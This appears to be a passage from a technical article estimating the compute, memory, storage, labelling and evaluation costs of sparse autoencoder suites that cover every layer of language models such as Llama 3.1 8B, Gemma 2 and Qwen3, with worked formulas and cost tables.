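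For larger models, developers have often trained SAEs on only one layer. Goodfire released an SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet cover only the middle layer, and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-4 also cover one layer. These two laboratories put their resources into width. Anthropic's largest SAE has 34 million latents, more than the roughly 21 million in all of Llama Scope's SAEs combined.

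## What covering every layer costs in compute, memory and storage

Suppose a suite has one SAE for each layer, all of the same size and trained on the same text. *Group-SAE* divides the compute for such a suite into two parts:

$$\text{total} = A + L\,T.$$

$A$ is the compute for running the language model over the text to produce activations, $L$ is the number of layers, and $T$ is the compute for training one SAE. $A$ appears only once because one pass through the model produces every layer's activations.

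Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. To process a token, a model uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A model with $P$ parameters therefore needs about $2P$ FLOPs per token, which is the value of $A$ per token. Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, because working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4. An SAE with $M$ latents for vectors of length $d$ has $dM$ weights in its encoder and $dM$ in its decoder, so per token

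$$T \approx 6 \times 2dM = 12\,dM.$$

The 45-millisecond training step from Gemma Scope supports this estimate. The formula gives $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPs for that step, and Lieberum and colleagues calculated that it used 50.8% of the capacity of their eight TPUv3 chips. Together, these figures imply that each chip has a capacity of about 126 trillion FLOPs per second, close to the 123 trillion that Google gives.

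If the suite covers $S$ sites at $K$ sparsity levels and in several widths $M_w$, the total per token becomes

$$2P + L\,S\,K \sum_w 12\,d\,M_w.$$

The first term stays the same no matter how many SAEs share the activations. The formula counts only arithmetic, so it can underestimate how long a narrow SAE takes to train. Lieberum and colleagues found that for small SAEs, moving activations onto the chips took longer than the training step.

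### One SAE per layer for Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. At an expansion factor of 32, an SAE for one layer has 131,072 latents and about 1.07 billion parameters. The table gives the costs for one layer and for all 32, again assuming 16 bytes per weight during training.

| | One layer | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| SAE parameters | 1.07 billion | 34 billion |
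| FLOPs per token to train the SAEs | 6.4 × 10⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Memory for weights and optimiser | 17 GB | 550 GB |
| Finished weights in 16-bit numbers | 2.1 GB | 69 GB |
| Activations for a billion tokens in 16-bit numbers | 8.2 TB | 262 TB |

The SAEs have more than four times as many parameters as the model they describe. Running the model takes $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per token, about a thirteenth of the compute needed to train the SAEs, so $A$ is 7% of the total.

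Training this suite also takes more than four times as much compute per token as pretraining Llama 3.1 8B, which took about $6 \times 8 \times 10^9 = 4.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per token. But SAEs need far less text. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs. Training the suite on 8 billion tokens would take $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, or 0.25% of that. This would take about 4,000 GPU-hours on A100s running at 40% of their nominal speed.

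The activations take up the most storage, but researchers can delete them after training or regenerate them instead of storing them. The finished SAEs fit on an ordinary disk.

Stored activations take up a lot of space even for small models and short training runs. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) covers Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells whose activation vectors each have 1,152 numbers. Its activations for 18 layers took up 336 GB in 32-bit numbers, or 18.7 GB per layer, which is only about 4 million vectors each. Storing a billion vectors per layer would take 83 TB for all 18 layers.

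### What sparse kernels change

The estimate of $12\,dM$ assumes that training multiplies by every weight at every step, including the weights of inactive latents. A sparse kernel is a GPU routine that skips the multiplications by zero. For an SAE with $k$ active latents per token, these are the steps that remain:

1. The encoder computes the input to all $M$ latents, because training can't otherwise tell which ones will be active. This takes $2dM$ FLOPs.
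2. The decoder adds up the directions of the $k$ active latents, which takes $2dk$.
3. The backward pass computes gradients for the decoder weights, the latent activations and the encoder weights, again only for the active latents. This takes $6dk$.

With 50 active latents in the Llama example, the first step takes 1.07 billion FLOPs and the other two together take 1.6 million, so $T$ falls to about a sixth. The total for the suite falls proportionally less, from $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ to $5.0 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs per token, because $A$ does not shrink. Running the language model then accounts for nearly a third of the compute.

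Sparse kernels usually reduce running time by less than they reduce FLOPs, because GPUs multiply large dense matrices more efficiently than they fetch scattered columns from memory. Sparse kernels also don't reduce the number of weights or the size of the stored activations.

### What the published suites cost

Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute needed to train GPT-3. In their announcement, they say it used about 15% of the compute needed to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to run a larger model that produced Gemma's training targets.

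The two shares imply similar amounts of compute. Both estimates assume that training takes 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. That comes to $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, and a fifth of it is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. Google trained Gemma 2 9B, which has about 9.2 billion parameters, on 8 trillion tokens. That comes to $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, and 15% of it is $6.6 \times 10^{22}$.

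Lieberum and colleagues trained their narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, those with a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Putting these token counts into the cost formula gives an estimate of the compute used to train each part of the suite at a single sparsity level.

| Part of Gemma Scope | SAEs | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer and site of Gemma 2 2B, 16K latents | 78 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
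| Every layer and site of Gemma 2 2B, 66K latents | 78 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Every layer and site of Gemma 2 9B, 16K latents | 126 | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Every layer and site of Gemma 2 9B, 131K latents | 126 | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| Three layers of each model, residual stream only, a million latents | 6 | 3.6 × 10²¹ |

The first four rows add up to $7.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs. The six SAEs with a million latents used about half as much compute as the 408 that cover every layer and site. The full release has more than 2,000 SAEs, or about five sparsity levels for each combination. If all rows had five sparsity levels, the total would be $5.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, most of the reported figure. Additional SAEs and experiments could account for the rest.

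Training one SAE with 16K latents on the residual stream at each layer of Gemma 2 9B would have taken only about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, or 0.03% of the model's training compute. Gemma Scope used hundreds of times as much compute because it has three sites, about five sparsity levels and much wider dictionaries.

Each extra site adds a new set of activations to store, while SAEs with other widths or sparsity levels can reuse those already on disk. Activations from 8 billion tokens, at three sites in every layer of both smaller models, took up about 17 pebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20. Using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers would have halved the storage. Lieberum and colleagues found that switching the finished SAEs and the language model to 16-bit numbers made almost no difference to the results, but they did all their training in 32-bit.

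According to McDougall and colleagues, producing Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. The suite needed nearly five times as much storage as the first Gemma Scope, which used 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes).

Covering the instruction-tuned models as well as the pretrained ones doubles the number of dictionaries. With the sites and transcoders listed in Google DeepMind's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, that makes eight per layer for each choice of width and sparsity. The compute need not double, however. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models are finetuned from those for the pretrained ones, which should take less training than starting from scratch.

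### Costs for a small laboratory

Academic groups often train an SAE for only one layer because their application needs only one. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, used SAEs to choose and order math problems for training a language model. They trained an SAE with an expansion factor of 64 on layer 27 of Qwen3-1.7B, using 80 GB of text from educational web pages and Wikipedia. Training took 29 hours on four A100 GPUs, or 116 GPU-hours.

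Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, so repeating the run at each of them would take 3,248 GPU-hours, or 34 days on the same four GPUs. This is probably an overestimate, because it includes computing the activations 28 times. By the compute formula, each token takes $3.4 \times 10^9$ FLOPs to run the model and $3.2 \times 10^9$ to train one SAE. If all 28 SAEs shared one set of activations, the compute would fall by about half, to the equivalent of roughly 1,600 GPU-hours. Sharing saves this much because $A$ is about as large as $T$ in this small model. It would save far less if training the SAEs took most of the compute in each run.

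FLOPs are an unreliable guide to GPU-hours, though. Jing and colleagues trained a second SAE on layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with the same text and expansion factor. That model's vectors have 1,536 numbers instead of 2,048, so training should have taken 44% fewer FLOPs, but it took 352 GPU-hours, three times as many as for the first SAE. Differences in software, data loading or GPU use can evidently outweigh a large difference in arithmetic.

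Training the two SAEs took 468 GPU-hours in total, while using them to select the training problems took about 33 on a similar type of GPU. Jing and colleagues point out that no public SAEs for Qwen models existed when they started, and that later projects can use those of *Qwen-Scope*. A public suite saves other groups from training their own SAEs, but only for the models it covers. *Qwen-Scope* includes Qwen3-1.7B but not Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

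### Why wider dictionaries need more text

At a fixed number of tokens, doubling an SAE's width doubles $T$. But a wider SAE also needs more tokens, because each latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it is active. With 50 active latents per token, the average latent is active about 381,000 times in a billion tokens if the dictionary has 131,072 latents, but only about 3,100 times if it has 16 million. The latents that a wider dictionary adds also tend to represent rarer things, which take more text to learn.

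Gao and colleagues measured how many tokens SAEs of different widths needed before training stopped improving them. The number grew roughly as $M^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. Since the cost per token grows in proportion to $M$, the total grows as

$$M \times M^{0.65} = M^{1.65}.$$

Ten times as many latents would therefore need 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute, yet each latent would have only about 45% as many examples to learn from as before. Gao and colleagues argue that this trend must eventually break, because the number of examples per latent would otherwise approach zero. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, compute grows as $M^2$.

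Developers of large suites have not always increased their training text this quickly. Gemma Scope's widest SAEs have 64 times as many latents as its narrowest, but Lieberum and colleagues trained them on only four times as many tokens. An exponent of 0.6 would require twelve times as many. The rule may not apply exactly to their JumpReLU SAEs, but those with a million latents are probably further from convergence than the narrow ones. Stopping early can still be sensible, and Gao and colleagues recommend a compromise between training to convergence and achieving the lowest error for a given amount of compute.

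Widening an SAE reduces its reconstruction error by less and less. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs as a function of width and the number of active latents. With 32 active latents and a width of 131,072, the formula gives an error 0.42 times that of always guessing the mean activation. With ten times as many latents, the figure is 0.35, and with a hundred times as many, it is 0.30. The formula also includes a term that doesn't depend on width, which is 0.20 for 32 active latents, so under this formula no dictionary would get below that error, however wide it was. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may contain other structure, such as noise, that SAEs can't capture efficiently.

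Wide dictionaries can also waste compute on dead latents. Gao and colleagues report that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Gao's team found that up to 90% of latents could die without preventive measures, but with their methods, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents.

These results suggest how a complete dictionary could take more compute to train than the model it describes. Gao and colleagues trained their SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, for a single layer of GPT-4. Training an SAE of that width on that many tokens for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would take about $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPs without sparse kernels, or 1.4 times the compute of Llama's pretraining. With sparse kernels, it would take about a quarter of the pretraining compute.

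It is unknown whether 16 million latents would be enough for a layer of Llama. GPT-4 would probably need more, since Gao and colleagues found that SAEs for larger language models need more latents to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly as width increases. A complete dictionary would also need latents for very rare features. If a feature occurs once in a billion tokens and learning it takes 1,000 examples, training would take a trillion tokens. Training even the suite with 131,072 latents per layer on that many tokens would take about 30% as much compute as pretraining Llama.

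### Cheaper designs for a single SAE

Most changes to SAE design affect how latents become active and leave the decoder dense, so each latent can write to every coordinate of the activation vector. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) instead restricts each latent to a few coordinates. The method randomly chooses $q$ coordinates for each latent before training and then trains only the decoder weights at those positions, which reduces the number of decoder weights from $dM$ to $qM$. The encoder reuses the same weights.

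Random choices work because different latents rarely get the same coordinates. If every small group of latents covers many different coordinates, and no latent puts most of its weight on just a few of them, then two different sets of active latents can't produce the same vector. Mendoza-Smith proves this for activations without noise, but says the conditions are worst-case and his experiments may not meet them. His control experiments indicate that the results depend on the variety of coordinates, not only on having fewer weights.

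In Qwen2.5-3B, whose vectors have 2,048 coordinates, an Expander SAE with 7 coordinates per latent has 293 times fewer decoder weights than an ordinary SAE. It achieves 84% of the ordinary SAE's score for recovered prediction loss. That score uses a zeroed activation as its baseline, which inflates the score of any SAE on the residual stream. The main experiments, on Pythia-70M, also used only 200,000 training tokens, while the large suites used billions.

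If the same compression worked for Llama 3.1 8B, a suite for all 32 layers would have about 59 million decoder weights instead of 17 billion. The weights and optimiser data would take about 1 GB instead of 550 GB. All the SAEs could then train on a single GPU during one pass through the language model, without stored activations. Researchers would still have to run the model, so $A$ would stay the same.

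The compression may also change what the latents represent. A feature's direction in the residual stream can be spread over all 2,048 coordinates. If it is spread evenly, a latent limited to 7 coordinates can have a cosine of at most

$$\sqrt{7/2048} \approx 0.06$$

with that direction. Representing the feature accurately would take many latents together, even though the purpose of an SAE is to represent it with one. A good reconstruction score is therefore not enough to show that an Expander SAE is a cheaper version of the same dictionary.

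### Does the cost grow with depth?

If a model gains layers and nothing else changes, the cost of the suite grows in proportion. Both parts of the formula do, since a model with twice as many layers also takes about twice as much compute to run. But the model itself becomes more expensive to train at the same rate. In a standard transformer, each layer has about $12d^2$ parameters, $4d^2$ in the attention block and $8d^2$ in the MLP. An SAE with expansion factor $c$ has $2cd^2$. For a suite with one SAE per layer,

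$$\frac{\text{SAE parameters}}{\text{model parameters}} \approx \frac{2c\,d^2 L}{12\,d^2 L} = \frac{c}{6}.$$

At an expansion factor of 32, the suite has roughly five times as many parameters as the model. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of layers, because both parameter counts grow in proportion to it.

*Qwen-Scope* illustrates this. The table gives the number of parameters in its two SAEs per layer, calculated from the sizes that *Qwen-Scope* lists.

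| Model | Layers | Vector length | SAE parameters | Relative to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24 | 2,048 | 6.4 billion | 3.2 times |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 7.5 billion | 4.4 times |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 4,096 | 34 billion | 3.8 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 39 billion | 4.8 times |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 107 billion | 4.0 times |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 2,048 | 27 billion | 0.8 times |
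| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 32 billion | 1.1 times |

Among the five dense models, the ratio does not rise with depth. It is lower for the two mixture-of-experts models because they have many MLP weights but narrow residual streams. However, their SAEs take more compute to train, relative to training the model itself. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so training its SAEs takes about eleven times as much compute per token as training the model, compared with four times for Qwen3.5-27B.

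The total compute, memory and storage needed grow faster than depth in practice, because developers usually make deeper models wider as well. At a fixed expansion factor, the size of each SAE grows with the square of the vector length. For a hypothetical model with 120 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, each SAE would have 17 billion parameters at an expansion factor of 32. The full suite would have about 2 trillion, 60 times as many as for Llama 3.1 8B, with a factor of 3.75 from the extra layers and 16 from the longer vectors. Storing a billion tokens of activations at every layer would take 3.9 petabytes. Training a single SAE would take 275 GB of memory for weights and optimiser data, so it would need several GPUs.

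Gao's results suggest that larger models may also need higher expansion factors, which would raise the cost relative to pretraining. If researchers regenerate the activations separately for every layer, the compute for running the language model grows with the square of the depth. The number of weights grows at the same rate in some designs that connect each layer to all later ones. Sharing an SAE among several layers slows the growth in cost.

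*Group-SAE* says that training an SAE for every layer becomes increasingly impractical as models grow. That is true for a group with a fixed budget, but less so for a company that develops the models, because its budget for training them grows too. SAEs are much larger than simpler tools at any layer. A linear probe for one property has about one weight for each number in the activation vector, so probes at all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would have about 131,000 weights, compared with 34 billion for the SAEs.

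## Labelling, running and replacing the autoencoders

Training an SAE produces latents that are numbered but not described. Before researchers can use a per-layer suite to interpret a model, they have to find out what the latents respond to and check that the SAEs work. Running the SAEs then takes memory and time, and some of the work has to be repeated when the developer changes the model.

### Describing latents automatically

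Suites contain far too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline with three steps:

1. Run the language model and the SAE over 10 million tokens of web text, and record where each latent is active.
2. Show an explainer model 40 passages that activate the latent, each 32 tokens long, with markers around the tokens on which it fires. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, writes a short description.
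3. Give the description and some new passages to a scorer model, which predicts which passages activate the latent.

The scorer can test a description in several ways. In detection, it judges whole passages. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones. A description that gets the tokens right but the context wrong can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend more than one score. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.59 for detection.

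An explainer that is given only the passages that activate a latent most strongly tends to produce a precise description that misses the weaker activations. Using passages from the whole range of activation strengths can make the description too broad to be useful. Some latents are easier to describe by what they do to the model's output. For example, one latent at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description.

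Wide dictionaries need more text at this stage too. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 30% were active no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. In an SAE with 16,000 latents for the same model, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times. The wide SAE's latents were inactive partly because the passages were shorter than the 1,024 tokens used in training. With passages of that length, only 5% of them were never active.

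### The bill for a full suite

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million latents at $200, which looks low even by their own prices. Their scoring costs imply a price of about 34 cents per million tokens. At that price, the 40 passages for each latent would alone cost $435 per million latents.

Scoring latents costs much more than describing them. With 100 test passages per latent and Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, the estimated cost per 100,000 latents is $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures are $5,500 and $6,200. Describing a million latents and scoring them both ways with Llama would therefore cost $12,840, of which less than 2% is for the descriptions. Most of the scorer's input is the same instructions each time, so scoring would cost only about 30% as much with a provider that didn't charge for repeated text.

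Later reported costs vary widely. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 latents of Llama 3.2 1B, $5 for descriptions and $45 for scores. That is 9.3 cents per latent, about seven times the Llama estimate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) spent about $30 in total on language model calls to describe and score 1,000 latents in each of 20 runs, which is at most 0.15 cents per latent.

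The table applies these prices to one wide SAE for GPT-4 and to three sets that cover every layer of a model.

| Dictionaries | Latents | Descriptions only, at $200 per million | Chanin's price | Llama estimate with both scores | Price paid for the 540 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE per layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 131K latents each | 4.2 million | $840 | $6,300 | $54,000 | $390,000 |
| One layer of GPT-4, as trained by Gao and colleagues | 16 million | $3,200 | $24,000 | $205,000 | $1.5 million |
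| All of Llama Scope | 21 million | $4,200 | $31,000 | $269,000 | $1.9 million |
| Gemma Scope 2, the single-layer SAEs that cover every layer | 314 million | $63,000 | $470,000 | $4.0 million | $29 million |

Labelling can cost more than training. Training the suite in the first row on 8 billion tokens would take about 4,000 GPU-hours, or $8,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Describing its latents would cost a tenth as much, but scoring every description in both ways as well would bring the total to nearly seven times the training cost.

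Researchers can avoid most of this expense. Scoring 1,000 latents in each of the 32 SAEs would cost about $400 at the Llama estimate and would show how good the descriptions are on average, though not which ones are wrong. Researchers can also describe only a few latents and let users describe others when they need them. Kruger's suite for Gemma 4 31B, for instance, came with descriptions of only about 0.1% of its latents.

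Newer methods often give the explainer more text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't. McDougall and colleagues also include passages that don't activate it. If each document is 500 tokens long, twenty contain about eight times as much text as Paulo's 40 passages, so the extra text used to get better descriptions can cancel out part of any fall in prices.

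The work of labelling latents grows with the number of layers, and some of it produces the same description several times. The "panic" latent that Balcells and colleagues traced through six layers of GPT-2 small would need six descriptions. Copying one description to all six latents would take less work, but someone would have to match the latents first.

### Checking the SAEs

Researchers use benchmarks to compare SAEs, because a good description doesn't show that the SAE itself is good. The most widely used set of benchmarks is SAEBench. Chanin tested six of its evaluations, mostly on SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and recorded the compute he used.

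Training his 16 SAEs for the language model took about 84 hours on one H100 GPU, while evaluating them took 500 to 650 hours. Evaluation took longer because he evaluated each SAE repeatedly during training, at 244 checkpoints in all, and each full evaluation took 2 to 2.7 hours. An SAE trained on 1.5 billion tokens took 12 hours to train, so a single evaluation at the end would add about a fifth to that time. At the same speed, evaluating once all 2,256 single-layer SAEs that cover every layer in Gemma Scope 2 would take 4,600 to 6,000 GPU-hours, and the larger models would probably be slower.

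Two of the evaluations turned out to be unreliable:

- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a classifier trained on data in which, for example, all doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
- **Targeted probe perturbation** removes the latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession, and measures whether the classifiers for other professions keep working.

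With 500 latents removed, scores on both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin also used artificial activations built from known features, so he could construct a perfect SAE. With ten latents removed, the perfect SAE scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. Targeted probe perturbation scores had almost no correlation with how closely an SAE's decoder directions matched the true features.

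The other evaluations were better but could not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each. Of 34 scores, only seven distinguished the variants more clearly than expected by chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. A team that used a single benchmark run to choose a design for a whole suite could easily pick the wrong one and repeat the mistake at every layer. The most reliable benchmark was a 113-task version of sparse probing, which tests whether a classifier can recognise a concept from a few latents.

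Chanin's controls also show that a description score can establish little. He shuffled the decoder of a *Gemma Scope* SAE, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. The description score stayed at 0.79, because it depends only on when latents fire. A latent with an accurate description may therefore affect the model in ways the description doesn't predict. An SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents still scored 0.69.

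### Running an SAE at every layer

Finding which latents are active requires only the encoders. For the Llama 3.1 8B suite with 131,072 latents per layer, the 32 encoders have 17 billion weights, about twice as many as the model. At 16-bit precision, the encoders take 34 GB and the model takes 16 GB. For each token, finding the active latents takes about $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ FLOPs and running the model takes $1.6 \times 10^{10}$, so reading every layer triples the compute.

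Running the encoders could also triple the waiting time when the model writes for a single user. To produce each token, the GPU has to fetch every weight from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The encoders increase the weights to fetch from 16 GB to 50 GB. If a researcher also wants to change the activations, the decoders have to be in memory too, which takes another 34 GB. The decoders add little arithmetic, because the reconstruction sums only the directions of active latents.

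Narrow SAEs take much less compute to run. With 16,384 latents at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, the encoders have about 1 billion weights in total, compared with the model's 2.6 billion. Running them at every layer would add less than 40% to the model's compute.

The autoencoders' outputs take up less space than the raw activations. With 50 active latents at each of 32 layers, a token has 1,600 latent activations. If each takes 6 bytes, 4 for the latent's index and 2 for its value, a token needs 9.6 kilobytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the raw activation vectors. Researchers could run the encoders once over a large set of texts and search the stored outputs later without running the model again.

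### How errors compound

SAEs that only read activations leave the model's predictions unchanged, even with one at every layer. Problems arise when researchers replace activations with reconstructions at several layers, for instance to test whether the latents alone can account for a computation. The second SAE was trained only on clean activations, but its input now contains the first one's error.

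A simple model shows why the result is hard to predict. Suppose each SAE adds an error $e$, and the layers up to the next SAE multiply any existing error by $g$. After $n$ SAEs the error is

$$e\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{n-1}).$$

With $e = 0.1$ and seven SAEs, the total error is about 0.2 if the layers halve the error, 0.7 if they pass it on unchanged, and 3.2 if they multiply it by 1.5. SAEs of the same quality can therefore do tolerable or severe damage, depending on whether the layers shrink or amplify their errors.

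In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) measured the prediction loss of Llama 3.1 8B when reconstructions from *Llama Scope* SAEs replaced its activations at several layers. Each SAE has 131,072 latents, of which 50 are active. The loss was 3.55 nats with SAEs at layers 10, 20 and 30, and almost 10 nats with five SAEs. At 10 nats, the model gives the correct token a typical probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Guessing uniformly among Llama's 128,256 tokens would give a loss of 11.8 nats. Seven SAEs at other layers gave a lower loss than five, 7.83 nats, so the choice of layers matters as well as their number.

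Researchers can avoid the damage by adding back what each SAE missed as an error term. The reconstruction plus the error term equals the original activation, so the model runs exactly as before. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes circuits harder to interpret, because part of the computation passes through error terms that no latent describes.

### Adapting the model to its SAEs

Chen's team instead changed the language model. Their method uses low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

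$$\hat{h}(x) = W_0x + ABx.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adaptation has rank 64, then $A$ has 64 columns and $B$ has 64 rows. Together they contain about 520,000 weights, 3% as many as $W_0$. Training leaves the SAE unchanged and adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the adapted model, with the SAE in place, predicts nearly the same next words as the original model without it.

In tests with *Gemma Scope* SAEs, this removed 30% to 55% of the loss added by inserting a single SAE, after training on only 15 million tokens. The effect was larger when several SAEs were in place. In Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. The largest trained set had 15 SAEs, which replaced fewer than half of the model's 32 layers.

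Adaptation can also save training time. For an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, reaching a loss of 2.60 took 12 hours by training the SAE and then adapting, 37 hours by training the SAE directly on the model's predictions, and 59 hours by training the SAE alone.

The drawback is that the latents describe the adapted model. Two models can make the same predictions through different computations, and the adapted model may rely less on whatever the SAEs represented badly. This matters little to a developer who releases the adapted model, but someone who wants to know how the original model works would need further evidence that the adaptation did not change the relevant computation.

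### Fine-tuned and pruned models

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it on conversations. Fine-tuning changes the weights but starts from those of the base model, so most directions in the residual stream can keep their meaning. An SAE trained on the base model therefore has a reasonable chance of working on the chat model.

McDougall and colleagues cite *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that adapting base-model SAEs to a chat model typically doesn't require reinitialising many latents, and that the SAEs keep their reconstruction quality and interpretability.

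In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) report that an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B had a delta loss of 0.863 nats in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. They conclude that the SAE transfers.

On these figures, the SAE does about equally badly on both models. By comparison, none of the *Gemma Scope* SAEs that Chen and colleagues adapted added more than about 0.4 nats beforehand, judging by the added loss they report after adaptation and the share that adaptation removed. Farrell and colleagues also measured the loss on ordinary web text, where a chat model should behave most like its base model. And an average can hide a serious failure, since the whole difference of 0.023 nats could come from an extra 2.3 nats on 1% of tokens.

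Their main experiment is better evidence. They used base-model SAEs to suppress knowledge about biological weapons in the chat model, by setting 10 to 20 biology latents to negative values whenever they were active. This made the model get many questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. The method worked much less well when they replaced these latents' decoder directions with those of random latents. The original directions therefore still had specific effects in the chat model, though the intervention also damaged answers on unrelated subjects.

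Transfer can fail for behaviour that fine-tuning introduces. Chen and colleagues cite another finding by Kissane's group, that SAEs trained on chat data contained a latent for refusing requests while SAEs trained on general text did not. They also cite Kutsyk and colleagues, who found that whether a base-model SAE works on a chat model depends on the language model. People often want to study refusal in chat models, so a suite that transfers well on average can still lack the latents its users need.

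McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned their base-model SAEs for the Gemma chat models on user prompts from two public collections, with responses generated by the chat models. Starting from the base-model SAEs made training converge faster. It also lets researchers compare a latent before and after fine-tuning, because each latent keeps its position in the dictionary. The old description can serve as a first guess for the new latent, but someone has to check whether the latent's meaning has changed.

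Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to make it cheaper to run, also starts from existing weights. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the attention and MLP weights in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

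| Site | Variance explained by the original SAE | Variance explained by the new SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 80.2% | 85.9% |
| MLP output | 63.1% | 75.0% |
| Residual stream | 86.7% | 88.3% |

In the residual stream, the original SAE added 0.11 nats of prediction loss, compared with 0.17 for the new one. Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining for each compressed version may be unnecessary. The evidence is strongest for the residual stream, where the original SAE loses little on either measure. At the MLP output, it leaves 37% of the variance unexplained, compared with 25% for the new one.

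Some of their other evidence is weaker than it seemed at the time, because it relied partly on the two evaluations that Chanin later found unreliable. On a test of whether latents can change one fact about a city or person without changing others, the new SAE for the MLP output did much worse than the original, scoring 0.19 against 0.55 for cities and their countries. Although the new SAE explains more variance, it separates facts so poorly that it may have been a weak baseline for comparison. The experiments also covered only pruning, so they don't show whether SAEs still work after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits.

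### New generations

A new generation of models usually starts from new random weights, so an old SAE is unlikely to work on it. The small transformers in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* differed only in their random seeds, yet they could not share an SAE without a correction. New generations also tend to change the training data, the number of layers or the length of the activation vectors. If the length changes, the old SAE can't take the new activations as input.

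Linear maps between models, like those in the model-stitching experiments, can reduce the training a new SAE needs, but each new model still needs its own SAEs. Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, for example, each have their own. Each new suite also needs new descriptions and evaluations. Software and experience carry over. For example, McDougall and colleagues largely kept the training method of the first *Gemma Scope*.

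The cost of full coverage therefore depends on how often a developer trains new models from scratch. A developer that released one base model and ten fine-tuned versions might need one full suite of autoencoders and ten cheaper updates, while one that trained eleven models separately would need eleven full suites.

### Whether sharing solves the problem

These costs may matter little if one group pays to produce a suite of SAEs and everyone else downloads it. If a suite costs $F$ to produce and has $n$ users, and each spends $v$ on running and checking the SAEs, the cost per user is $F/n + v$. With 100 users, even the $54,000 for describing and scoring the Llama suite comes to $540 each.

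Chanin, Chen, Farrell, Gupte and their co-authors all used public SAE suites for at least part of their work. Paulo and colleagues also published their descriptions for several sets of SAEs, so other researchers don't have to pay to generate them again. For popular open models, covering every layer is already cheap for everyone except the group that produces the SAEs and descriptions.

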